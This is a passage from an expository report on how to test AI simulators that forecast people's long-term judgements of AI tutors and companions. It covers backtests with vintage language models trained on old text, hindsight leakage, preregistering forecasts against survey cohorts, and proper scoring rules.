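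A link to income isn't enough to predict how he will judge his education. Researchers would also need adults' opinions of their schooling, matched to their old school records, and would have to assume that people who grew up with AI tutors will use the same standards. A simulator that predicts an adult's opinion from a boy's school history relies on much the same assumption, but the assumption is buried in the model, so the developer can't read off a figure like the £150 and check whether it still holds.

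### Children followed into adulthood

Earlier programmes show that early test scores can be very misleading. In the 1960s, the Perry Preschool programme in Ypsilanti, Michigan, gave daily classes and weekly home visits to poor Black children aged three and four. Researchers followed 58 children who attended and 65 who did not. Those who attended had higher IQs at five, but most of the advantage had gone by about eight.

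An evaluator who stopped then might have called Perry a failure. But by age 40, 60% of those who had attended earned at least $20,000 a year, compared with 40% of those who had not. They were also less likely to have been arrested five or more times (36% compared with 55%). Heckman, Pinto and Savelyev (2013) traced much of the adult benefit to better behaviour in childhood. A surrogate index based on IQ at ten would have missed nearly all of that benefit, but including behaviour in the index could have captured much more of it.

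Fading scores don't always precede adult benefits, though. Durkin and colleagues (2022) followed 2,990 children who had applied to Tennessee's state preschool programme. Children offered a place did better at the end of preschool than those who weren't, but by sixth grade they had lower test scores and more disciplinary problems, and nobody yet knows how they will fare at 40.

A simulator could learn from its training text that Perry's early gains faded but its children still benefited as adults, and then expect the same of any intervention whose gains fade. That would be a mistake with AI tutoring. Perry's children spent their mornings with teachers who also visited their homes, and an AI tutor might reduce that kind of contact. Perry's adult results also measure earnings and arrests, so they don't show how the boy will judge his tutors, which he will remember. People can benefit from preschool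 without remembering enough of it to have an opinion.

### National programmes

Estonia is making the most ambitious attempt to study AI in schools as pupils use it. Its AI Leap programme began in 2025 and, according to Apolitical, combines a learning app for students, training for teachers and research into whether both work. Eurydice, the European education information network, reported in November 2026 that the programme was expanding across general and vocational education.

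OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18, run with the University of Tartu and Stanford. The study's measures track each student's persistence, motivation and memory over time, and can include exam results where schools provide them. OpenAI developed these measures after a trial with over 300 college students, in which ChatGPT's study mode raised microeconomics scores by about 15% but made no clear difference in neuroscience. OpenAI also helped to build the Estonian app, so exams set and marked by others would be valuable.

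The Estonian study lasts several months, which is long for this field but far too short to show what the students will think as adults. Also, once every school in a nationwide programme has the app, researchers can compare its users only with older students or foreign ones, who differ in many other ways.

A risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics lists 12 things that could go wrong. One is that an app controlled by a foreign company might pass on values that conflict with Estonia's. A change in students' values could affect how they later judge their schooling. Measures of persistence and memory wouldn't detect that change, so researchers would need to record what students value before they start using the app.

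England's new trials will be more tightly controlled but will not last any longer. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* (2026) announces three trials for 2027. The first compares Google's Guided Learning with ordinary help for maths homework over six weeks. The second tests science pupils one to two weeks after a revision session, and the third tests biology pupils about three weeks after their lessons. The biology trial will also examine whether pupils can tell when to leave a task to AI, a skill that may matter more to the boy at 25 than the biology he remembers.

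Either country could extend its research cheaply by asking students for permission to contact them again and to link their answers to education and tax records. If Estonia did this now, it could ask its current students for their views when they reach 25, between 2033 and 2035. But they had human teachers throughout primary school, so they could judge only what AI added to the end of their education. The first people able to judge a whole childhood with AI tutors are still in primary school or younger.

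## Could a simulator have foreseen how people came to judge earlier technologies?

Nobody can yet score a forecast about a childhood with AI tutors or a decade with an AI companion. But people have lived through the arrival of the telephone, television and social media, and some later told survey researchers what they thought. A developer could run a backtest, in which a model without access to the outcome forecasts something that has already happened. For television, a model trained on nothing from after 1946 would simulate Americans who buy their first set, and the developer would compare the simulated buyers' opinions ten years later with those of real viewers.

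Nobody appears to have published a backtest of how people came to judge a technology. The models and surveys needed for one exist, but both have serious gaps.

### Why not tell a modern model to forget?

The easiest method would be to tell a current model to answer as if it were 1946. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such instructions work. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only information from before 2023. The answers to 201 questions became known before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the answers to the other 276 after every cutoff. If the models had complied, they would have done about equally well on both sets.

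The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. The later questions don't seem to have been much harder, since human forecasters had Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). The clearest comparison was on questions from the last three months of 2024, where DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered those months, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September 2024, scored 0.204 on the same questions, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that were new to both.

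Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. When the researchers asked for written reasoning, 98.8% of the explanations from models trained to reason contained no reference to anything after the date. Yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067). A developer could therefore find no anachronisms in simulated viewers' explanations and still have forecasts that depend on hindsight.

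The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and world affairs. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. Knowledge of television's effect on family life is probably hard to suppress too, because people have been writing about it for over 70 years.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found an even larger gap between a model's stated knowledge and its performance. They asked GPT-5 to predict past American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. When they added an instruction to assume an earlier date, the share of answers that included a claim to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Guessing would have scored about 27%.

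A developer could instead choose events from after a modern model's knowledge cutoff, but the model may know about events later than its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. They suggest leaving a margin of a few months or counting only events after the model's release. Using later events works for current opinion, as in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), which uses polls conducted after every model's training, but not for an opinion that takes ten years to form.

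Giving the model a search engine makes leakage worse. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much of the reasoning behind a model's forecasts relied on information from after the permitted date. For one model, the share rose from 5.2% to 13.1% when it could search the web, even with results restricted to earlier pages, because web pages often carry the wrong date or change after publication. Checking each claim separately brought the share down to 1.8%.

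Even the choice of question can give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a question someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can infer that she died before then, because otherwise the answer would still be unknown. Similarly, a forecaster asked how Americans felt after ten years of television can infer that television caught on. A fair backtest should therefore include inventions that failed, such as the newspapers that some American companies tried to send into homes by radio in the 1930s and 1940s.

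### Models that stop at a date

A vintage model avoids most of these problems because its developers train it only on text from before a chosen date. The largest described so far is Talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*), which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

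To see how the model responded to later history, they measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) ÷ length in bytes.

A model's surprise at a text is measured in bits per byte, so a model that gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ has a surprise of 1.2. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests the 1930 cutoff mostly works, but it is only weak evidence about forecasting ability. Some of the rise may come from words that were rare or unknown in 1930.

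Talkie also contains some information from after its cutoff. One version named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get into the training data through books catalogued with the wrong date, or old books with a modern introduction or footnotes.

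Post-training adds more modern influence. Levine and colleagues taught Talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but they also used Claude to rate its replies and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this gives Talkie some modern habits; an earlier version wrote in listicles after post-training.

TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff, 1913, and stricter post-training. For this training, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took almost all the words in the example replies from the old passages on which the replies were based. The model has 7.24 billion parameters, and nearly 98% of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library.

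They tested several vintage models on 1,744 historical events. The conversational version of Talkie gave the right year and accurate details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, compared with 6.2% for the best version of TypewriterLM. Neither did so for more than 0.1% of events after its cutoff, although Talkie met a looser standard that ignored the year for 0.9%. These low rates offer limited reassurance, because Talkie also failed to reproduce most of the earlier events. It may have absorbed later material that it can't reproduce on request but that still affects its answers.

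Some text from after 1913 leaked into TypewriterLM's training data because the library had catalogued journals under the year of their first issue. This is how the 1964 Civil Rights Act got into a model meant to stop at 1913. Luo and colleagues also warn that the model may have picked up later social values, which their questions about events wouldn't detect. Those values could distort a forecast of people's judgements more than leaked facts about events would.

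Other projects train a separate model for each of several cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about Polish-language vintage models, mentions Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT's 2003 version predates Facebook, so a developer could use it to forecast how people would come to judge social media. But ChronoGPT is small, and when Qian and colleagues tested five versions, all scored 27% to 29% on economic facts from before their cutoffs, hardly better than guessing.

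Larger models with yearly cutoffs do better. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues trained a series with up to 4 billion parameters in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026). The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven standard tests of reasoning and comprehension, above ChronoGPT's 48.9% but below the 66.1% scored by LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model without date restrictions. But the series starts in 2013, when social media was already part of everyday life.

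### Can a vintage model speak for people of its time?

Before asking a vintage model about the future, a developer should check that it can represent its own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 866 questions for this purpose. The questions come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and many specify whose view the model should give. One question is how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would assess a British official's influence on education in India. The historian's own words are the correct answer.

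The results depended on how the researchers scored the models. When they compared the probabilities that open models gave to the authentic and wrong answers, Talkie's base model did best. It also beat a model of the same design that Levine and colleagues had trained on modern web text. But on questions that call for a passage in a particular person's voice, it ranked the authentic answer first only 24.9% of the time. Each question had three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would succeed roughly 13% to 25% of the time.

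When the models had to write their own answers, modern ones did much better. On the same kind of question, the conversational version of Talkie scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. Modern models still tend to exaggerate the past, for example by making nineteenth-century women too pious.

GPT-5.6 can write a more convincing American of 1930 than Talkie can, but its training data includes much more about what happened next. For a backtest, it would be better to use Talkie's base model, with survey questions instead of free writing because Talkie writes the character poorly. A survey question has a fixed set of answers, so the developer can compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

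The closest published experiment, reported in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), put survey questions to Talkie for a different purpose. It adapted 12 moral questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and from Gallup polls first fielded between 1936 and 1969. One was about whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her. The experiment then had 240 people in Britain and the United States predict the answers of either Talkie or a modern model. Those who predicted Talkie's answers became less inclined to think that earlier generations cared more about being kind and honest.

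The experiment measured how a vintage model affects people today. It didn't test the model's predictions of how people would come to judge a new technology. Yakura and colleagues also caution against treating Talkie as a person sampled from 1930, and describe it as an extension of what people of the period wrote and others preserved.

### Which technologies could a developer use?

Few technologies allow a backtest, because it needs both a model trained only on data from before the technology spread and a survey of people who had lived with it.

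| Technology | Model with an early enough cutoff | Surveys of users | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone (patented 1876) | TimeCapsuleLLM, 1875 | None from the early decades | No ground truth, and a very weak model |
| Radio broadcasting (from about 1920) | TypewriterLM, 1913 | National surveys in the 1940s | Surveys came more than 20 years after broadcasting began |
| Television (spread from the late 1940s) | Talkie, 1930; Ranke-4B, 1946 | National surveys in 1960, 1970 and 1980 | Different people answered each time |
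| Social media (from the mid-2000s) | ChronoGPT, 2003 | Many, still continuing | Small models |

The telephone is the worst case because national opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s, more than 50 years after Americans first had telephones. TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, has an almost ideal cutoff, the year before the telephone was patented, but it answered no question fully correctly in tests by Luo and colleagues. A developer could look for opinions in letters and diaries, but the people who wrote them weren't a representative sample of telephone users.

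Social media has the best survey data. The Pew Research Center has asked American teenagers in multiple years how social media affects them and how it affects others their age. A simulator trained on public commentary might confuse the two. It is also hard to find a model that was trained before the answers were published and is good enough to predict them.

Television is a reasonable compromise. In 1960 the social scientist Gary Steiner surveyed American adults about their attitudes to television, and Robert Bower repeated many of the questions in 1970 and 1980. Fewer than one in ten American households had a television in 1950 and nearly nine in ten did by 1960, so many people in the first survey had lived with one for several years.

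### A backtest on television, step by step

Suppose the developer wants to forecast how American adults in 1960 would answer the question "Has television made your life better, made it worse, or made no difference?" This wording is invented to keep the example simple. In a real test, the developer would use Steiner's exact questions and select people who had owned a television for several years.

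The developer first chooses the cutoff. Talkie's would require a 30-year forecast, covering a period when the Depression and the war also changed American life. The 1946 version of Ranke-4B shortens the forecast to 14 years, and its training data covers radio in its heyday, so it is a better match for a forecast made in 2026 about 2036. Before using it, the developer should check for leaks by asking it about television programmes and stars of the 1950s.

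Next, the developer writes 1,000 personas whose age, sex, region, schooling and work match the 1950 census. One might be a machinist's wife in Ohio with three children. Each persona also needs a description of television that a reader in 1946 would understand. The developer can easily give away part of the outcome here, for example by saying that the family watches for five hours every evening. As with the Replika interviews, the developer should run the test twice, once with only the facts available in 1946 and once with the actual prices, programmes and viewing hours.

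The base model then reads the opening of an interview with each person and assigns a probability to each possible reply. These won't add up to 100%, because the interview could continue in many other ways, so the developer rescales them:

share saying "better" = P(better) ÷ [P(better) + P(no difference) + P(worse)].

If the three probabilities are 0.010, 0.006 and 0.004, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The replies should be about the same length, because every extra word lowers a reply's probability. The forecast is each reply's average share across all 1,000 personas.

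The forecast needs a simple rival. In 1945 researchers ran a national survey of what Americans thought of radio, which the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld analysed. A forecaster in 1946 could have assumed that people would judge television as they judged radio. The error of each forecast is

error = sum, over the three answers, of (forecast share − real share)².

With invented figures, the results might look like this:

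| | Better | No difference | Worse | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real viewers in 1960 | 60% | 25% | 15% | |
| Simulator | 45% | 20% | 35% | 0.065 |
| Same answers as for radio | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.020 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.112 |

The simulator does better than a forecast of equal shares, but its error is more than three times that of the radio forecast. A developer would have done better to rely on the radio survey than on the simulator. The same could be true of AI companions, for which the alternative forecast might come from surveys about pets, online friendships or social media.

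One question is not enough, so the developer should repeat the comparison for many questions and for groups such as parents, churchgoers and people who left school early. Predicting the later surveys is a harder test. In 1970 Bower found viewers less enthusiastic than in 1960, although they watched more. A simulator that gets 1960 right but predicts that enthusiasm will grow with use would miss the change that matters most for long-term planning.

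Results from modern models give some reason to expect that failure. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, had four models estimate how people in 40 countries had answered survey questions about values between about 1999 and 2023. The estimates were generally close to each country's most recent results. But they captured only part of the change over time, showed change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals in a country's direction. These models' training data could have included descriptions of the changes, whereas a vintage model would have to predict them.

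Because Steiner and Bower interviewed different people, the test can't show whether a simulator knows which viewers will change their minds.

### How much would the result prove?

A bad score could mean that nobody could have foreseen opinions of television, or just that the model was too weak. Testing Talkie's modern twin, which was trained on web text that discusses television, would help show which. If the twin also fails, the personas or prompts are probably at fault. If it succeeds where Talkie fails, hindsight is a likely reason, but Talkie's poor training text could also contribute. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Basic cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that enough old text survives to train a model about as capable as the original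 ChatGPT, which would still be far behind current models.

A good score would be hard to interpret too, because there have been so few transitions of this kind. Suppose a developer finds six usable technologies and asks only whether people's opinions of each became more or less favourable over time. A simulator that guessed at random would get at least five right about 11% of the time (7 chances in 64). The six cases wouldn't be fully independent, since people who had grown up with radio judged television against it. Testing the simulator on many questions about each technology would make each score more precise, but the sample would still be only six technologies.

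Another problem, which Underwood and colleagues note, is that published writing disproportionately reflects the experience of elites, while a national survey also includes people who never published anything. A researcher can prompt the model to answer as a machinist's wife, but if novelists and reformers wrote most of the text about such women, the answer may reflect the writers' views instead of the women's. Writing about AI companions has a similar gap, since light users contribute little of it.

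Even a simulator that passed every test based on television might fail with a technology that responds to each user. Television showed millions of people the same programme and couldn't answer any of them, and viewers could compare opinions with neighbours who had watched it the night before. The 25-year-old's companion responds to her alone. Social media is a closer precedent because it adjusts what it shows to each user, although much of what people value or resent there comes from other people. A developer who could run only one backtest should therefore probably choose social media, and wait for a better model with a cutoff before 2004.

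## How could a simulator's forecast be registered now and tested later?

A backtest can show how well a simulator would have predicted the effects of television or social media. To test its predictions about AI companions, a developer has to publish a forecast before the answers exist, which is called preregistration, and then wait for the answers. Preregistration rules out leakage, because the model can't have had access to answers that nobody has given yet, and it stops the developer from adjusting the forecast afterwards.

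The forecast would be tested against a prospective cohort study, which recruits people and then follows them over time. None of the simulator studies described so far registered a forecast against a cohort of companion users. The nearest precedent is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose organisers withheld the children's age-15 results while teams predicted them. Ziems and colleagues knew of no other shared task for predicting the results of a longitudinal study.

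### Choosing a cohort before its next survey

No large cohort of companion users seems to be recruiting openly at the end of 2026, so a developer would do best to start with people researchers have already surveyed. Besides the panels described earlier, these include a small group from *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which followed up with AI users a year after they took part in a five-week experiment.

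| Cohort | People | Surveys so far | Main weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI users (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,182 at first, 439 a year later | Two | Most people were lost, and the service is being sold |
| Adults in four countries (Folk and Dunn's panel, described by Hedrih) | Over 2,000 at first, 979 in all four surveys | Four in 12 months | Under a third used chatbots socially at any one time |
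| AI users from a 2024 experiment (*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*) | 149 at first, 114 a year later | The experiment and one follow-up | Very small |

The Character.AI panel fits best. Its members joined between September 2024 and September 2025, and about half had already used the service for more than a year. By late 2027, those in that half who kept using it would have at least three years' experience. The developer would need to ask the researchers whether they plan a third survey and agree on the questions with them before it opens.

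The options are even more limited for teenagers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review from September 2026, found mostly one-off surveys, case reports and self-reported data.

### Writing the forecast

With a cohort chosen, the developer would then:

1. agree with the cohort's researchers on the exact questions, answer options and survey dates;
2. freeze the simulator, including the model, prompts, personas and settings;
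3. run it for every participant and record a probability for every possible answer;
4. deposit the forecasts in a public registry that records the date, along with the baselines and the scoring program;
5. have someone else run the scoring program when the answers arrive.

At least one question should ask people to judge the experience afterwards. The developer could reuse the question suggested earlier for the Character.AI panel, which asks whether people are glad they used it, and offer five answers from "very sorry" to "very glad". Other questions could ask whether people still use the companion, how lonely they are and how much time they spend with friends.

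Exact wording matters because a vague question is hard to score. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used language models to write forecasting questions from the published plans of 39 studies. The models produced 14,103 questions, but only 5,307 could be matched to a reported result, and 1,459 passed the remaining checks. A developer who uses the survey's own questions avoids this loss and the judgement calls involved.

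The questions also have to stay the same from one survey to the next. Zhang and colleagues first asked people to pick their main reason for using chatbots, then a year later asked them to rate each reason separately, so the two sets of answers are hard to compare. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. The later-judgement question would also have no earlier answers to compare at first. The next survey could show how many people are glad, but it would take another survey after that to show who has changed their mind.

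Freezing the simulator means saving everything that could change its answers. Tian (2026), in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, had models rate humans and AI systems from 1 to 7 and cut each reply off after 12 tokens. Partly because of this limit, 13.7% of the replies contained no usable rating. The first version of the paper misreported the limit as 40 tokens, which Tian discovered by checking the saved logs. A developer should therefore register the settings file itself and a rule for handling unusable replies.

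The personas would be digital twins built from participants' earlier answers, with their consent. Because an individual forecast could identify a participant, the developer could publish only the totals and leave the individual forecasts with the cohort's researchers.

### Scoring yes-or-no answers

For a question such as "Do you still use it?", the developer can again use the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they really believe. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

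p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p.

Averaging the gaps without squaring them would not be a proper scoring rule, because it would reward false certainty. Suppose 70% of users will keep their companions. A forecaster who gives everyone a 70% chance has an average gap of 0.42, while one who gives everyone a 100% chance has a smaller average gap of 0.30.

### Scoring a whole distribution

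For questions with several ordered answers, the developer can use the ranked probability score, which is also proper. For one person on a five-point scale it is

score = sum, for k = 1 to 4, of (F(k) − O(k))²,

where F(k) is the forecast probability that the person answers k or lower, and O(k) is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The developer averages this over everyone who answers, and lower is better.

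This score matters because simulators so often get the spread wrong. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, found that synthetic respondents make some answers look nearly universal. Suppose 100 people answer the later-judgement question, where 1 is "very sorry" and 5 is "very glad", and the simulator predicts that almost everyone will be near the middle. With invented figures:

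| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 3.5 | 0.850 |
| Simulator | 0% | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | 3.5 | 1.085 |
| Last survey's answers | 15% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 45% | 3.7 | 0.860 |
| Equal shares | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 | 0.940 |

The top row shows the best possible score for a forecast that treats everyone alike. The simulator predicts the average exactly but has the worst score, below even a forecast that assigns every answer the same probability.

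It loses because of the people who are very sorry. For someone who answers 1, the simulator's score is

(0 − 1)² + (0.05 − 1)² + (0.50 − 1)² + (0.95 − 1)² ≈ 2.16,

compared with 1.20 for equal shares. For someone who answers 4, the simulator does better (0.26 compared with 0.60), but not by enough to make up for the fifth of users it left out.

The developer should also report how much of the gap could be due to chance. In this example, the simulator does worse than equal shares by 0.145, with a standard error of about 0.05. If only 20 people had answered, the standard error would be about 0.10, and the result would be inconclusive.

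### What does the simulator have to beat?

An accuracy score means little without a comparison, so the developer should register forecasts from several simple baselines alongside the simulator's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers.

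The simplest forecast assumes no change. For the group, it repeats the distribution of answers from the last survey. For an individual, it gives most of the probability to the person's previous answer and spreads the rest according to how often people changed their answers between earlier surveys.

Another extends the latest trend:

next average = last average + (last average − the one before).

In the Character.AI panel, average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, so this rule predicts 3.83 in the third. The rule may be hard to beat over one year, but its long-term predictions are absurd, since the average would fall below 1 six years after the second survey.

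A regression on earlier surveys can use more of each person's record:

next answer = a + b × last answer + c × last level of chatbot use.

The developer estimates a, b and c by fitting the regression to predict the second survey's results from the first's, then applies them to the second survey to predict the third. The developer then uses the typical size of the regression's past errors to turn its single prediction into a distribution. The new later-judgement question has no previous answers, so its first forecast could be compared only with human forecasts and a baseline that gives every answer an equal share.

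Researchers already collect human forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where they describe a study and invite people to predict its results before a closing date. The site lists 150 studies and more than 76,000 predictions, and each entry has a version number. In one entry, *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, researchers asked people to predict findings about the platform's own record in a ten-minute survey that closed in August 2025.

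That record is reasonably good. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results, in *Forecasting Social Science*. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the real effect well. Experts in a study's field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and confident forecasters were less accurate. The developer should therefore average many forecasts instead of relying on one expert in human-AI relationships.

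Some of these forecasts concern long follow-ups. The economist Chris Blattman writes on the platform's website that he asked experts to predict the results of a ten-year follow-up of an anti-violence programme, and that both their predictions and the results differed from what he had expected.

The developer could add one more rival forecast by interviewing a few people. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins estimated a group's average answer about as accurately as a sample of ten people would. If the same held for AI companionship, asking ten members of the cohort early would estimate its average answer about as accurately as simulating all of them.

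### Have models predicted results that nobody had published?

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) reported the largest test of this in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 preregistered American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans under each experimental condition, then predicted the effects by comparing the average answers between conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.85 in an earlier version of the paper. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by the model's knowledge cutoff, so memory can't explain the result.

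However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. The predictions were also less accurate for a second set of very large experiments, and *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that they correlated poorly with the results of field experiments. A companion cohort is more like a field experiment than a survey experiment, in which people read a message and respond within minutes. Averaging the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone, so the developer should register the average too.

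Vivalt asked models directly, without simulating participants, how large an effect each planned economics study would find. For 862 results released from May 2026 onwards, GPT-6 Astra's average error was 0.098 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time.

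This result is encouraging for forecasting, but it doesn't show that simulating people is the best method. The developer should also register a direct forecast, by giving the same model the cohort's documents and asking what share of people will choose each answer. An average error of 0.098 is about the size of the fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks, so a forecast this accurate could still miss most of the effects found so far. Vivalt ran the models after the results were out and had to rely on knowledge cutoffs and a search for earlier leaks. A registered forecast doesn't need these checks because it is made before the results exist.

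In at least one study, described in TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, the model predicted average scores months before anyone had filled in the questionnaires. But personality is fairly stable and psychologists have written about it for a century, whereas people's verdicts on three years with an AI companion are unstable and poorly documented.

### What could go wrong before the answers arrive?

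Some participants will drop out, and they will differ from those who stay. The Character.AI panel disproportionately lost its heaviest chatbot users and people with higher well-being, so the fall in average life satisfaction may partly reflect who came back. The developer should register a forecast for every original participant and a separate probability that each will answer. If the researchers later reach some of the missing participants, they can score those forecasts, but they can't learn the opinions of people who never reply.

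The product may change or close as well. Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI had declared bankruptcy. In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and said that the service would keep running. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the company's records of model updates even before that, so they couldn't tell which changes had affected their participants. The remedy is to follow the people wherever they go and register conditional forecasts. Suppose the developer gives a 30% chance to a closure or major change, and predicts that 45% of users would be glad they had used the service if that happened and 65% if it didn't. The overall forecast is

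0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 65% = 59%.

If the service closes and 46% say they are glad, the overall forecast is 13 points too high, but the conditional one is almost exactly right. The simulator modeled the users well but failed to predict what the company would do. The developer must define "major change" in advance so that it can't later pick whichever condition makes the forecast look more accurate.

Models can be withdrawn sooner than products. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* was still under revision when Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, so an additional test had to use a newer model. Researchers can still score a retired model's registered probabilities, but they can't rerun the simulator to find out why it failed. Tian was able to rerun all seven of the models in the study after the hosting service withdrew them, before the reviews arrived,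 because their weights were public. Tian downloaded the weights and confirmed that they were the official files by comparing hashes, short codes that change if a file does. The average ratings from the two rounds correlated at 0.98. A developer who wants to use a closed model should also register a forecast from an open one.

A published forecast may also alter what it predicts. Participants who read that most users will have regrets may start looking for some, and a company that reads it may change its product. For a forecast one year ahead, the developer can publish only the file's hash and release the file when the survey closes, so that anyone can check that the file hasn't changed. Sealing a ten-year forecast would be harder to justify, since its purpose is to warn developers in time. If a company acts on the warning and its users end up content, the forecast will look wrong even though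 the warning worked. A forecast conditional on the product staying the same would avoid this problem in principle, but once the company changes the product, no users remain to test it on.

Selective reporting is easier to prevent. If 20 worthless simulators each have a 5% chance of beating the baselines by luck, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Its developer could announce an impressive result, and the other 19 might say nothing. Each developer should name one main forecast and one main question, and the registry should list every entry whether or not its developer reports the score. Changes to the plan should also be public. The climate study lists five changes, including using 125 countries instead of the planned 112.

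There is no good way to test forecasts of rare harms. At OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group of 439 people would contain 0.3 cases on average and have a 74% chance of containing none. A simulator that left out such crises would score almost as well as one that included them. Even common outcomes are hard to study in a small cohort. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, differences of up to 0.43 standard deviations between the original experimental groups were not statistically significant.

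*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* suggests following adolescents who are already at high risk, such as patients from an inpatient unit. This would produce enough cases to test whether a simulator can predict which vulnerable users will get worse, but it wouldn't show how many vulnerable users there are. To estimate that number, a developer would need the company data that Linthicum also wants independent researchers to have. A developer who can't get the data should say that the registered forecast doesn't cover that number.

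### From two years to ten

Early scores are most useful when they are bad. If the simulator can't beat last year's answers one year ahead, a developer has no reason to rely on it for 2036, and should commit in advance to dropping it. A good score is weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the simulator is really better than the baselines at these distances, that a better one would win both of the first two rounds 80% of the time, and that a worse one would win both 20% of the time. After two wins, the chance that it is better rises to

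(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

This applies only to forecasts one or two years ahead. For a ten-year forecast, the developer must also estimate how often a simulator that is accurate over two years is still accurate over ten, and nobody has data on that for AI companions. Backtests on other technologies could give a rough estimate. The surrogate index has the same problem.

Two forecasts can also agree early and diverge later. Suppose that at the start, 70% of users are glad they have a companion. One simulator predicts that this share will fall by two percentage points every year. Another predicts a fall of two points in the first year, with each later fall 60% as large as the one before.

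| Year | Steady decline | Slowing decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 66% | 66.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 65% |

With 439 respondents, the standard error of these shares is about two percentage points, so the second year's survey couldn't distinguish between the two simulators' forecasts. But by the tenth year, one simulator forecasts that half of the users will not be glad, and the other forecasts a third.

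The developer can get more from the early surveys by tracking how quickly the simulator's advantage shrinks:

skill = 1 − (simulator's score ÷ best baseline's score).

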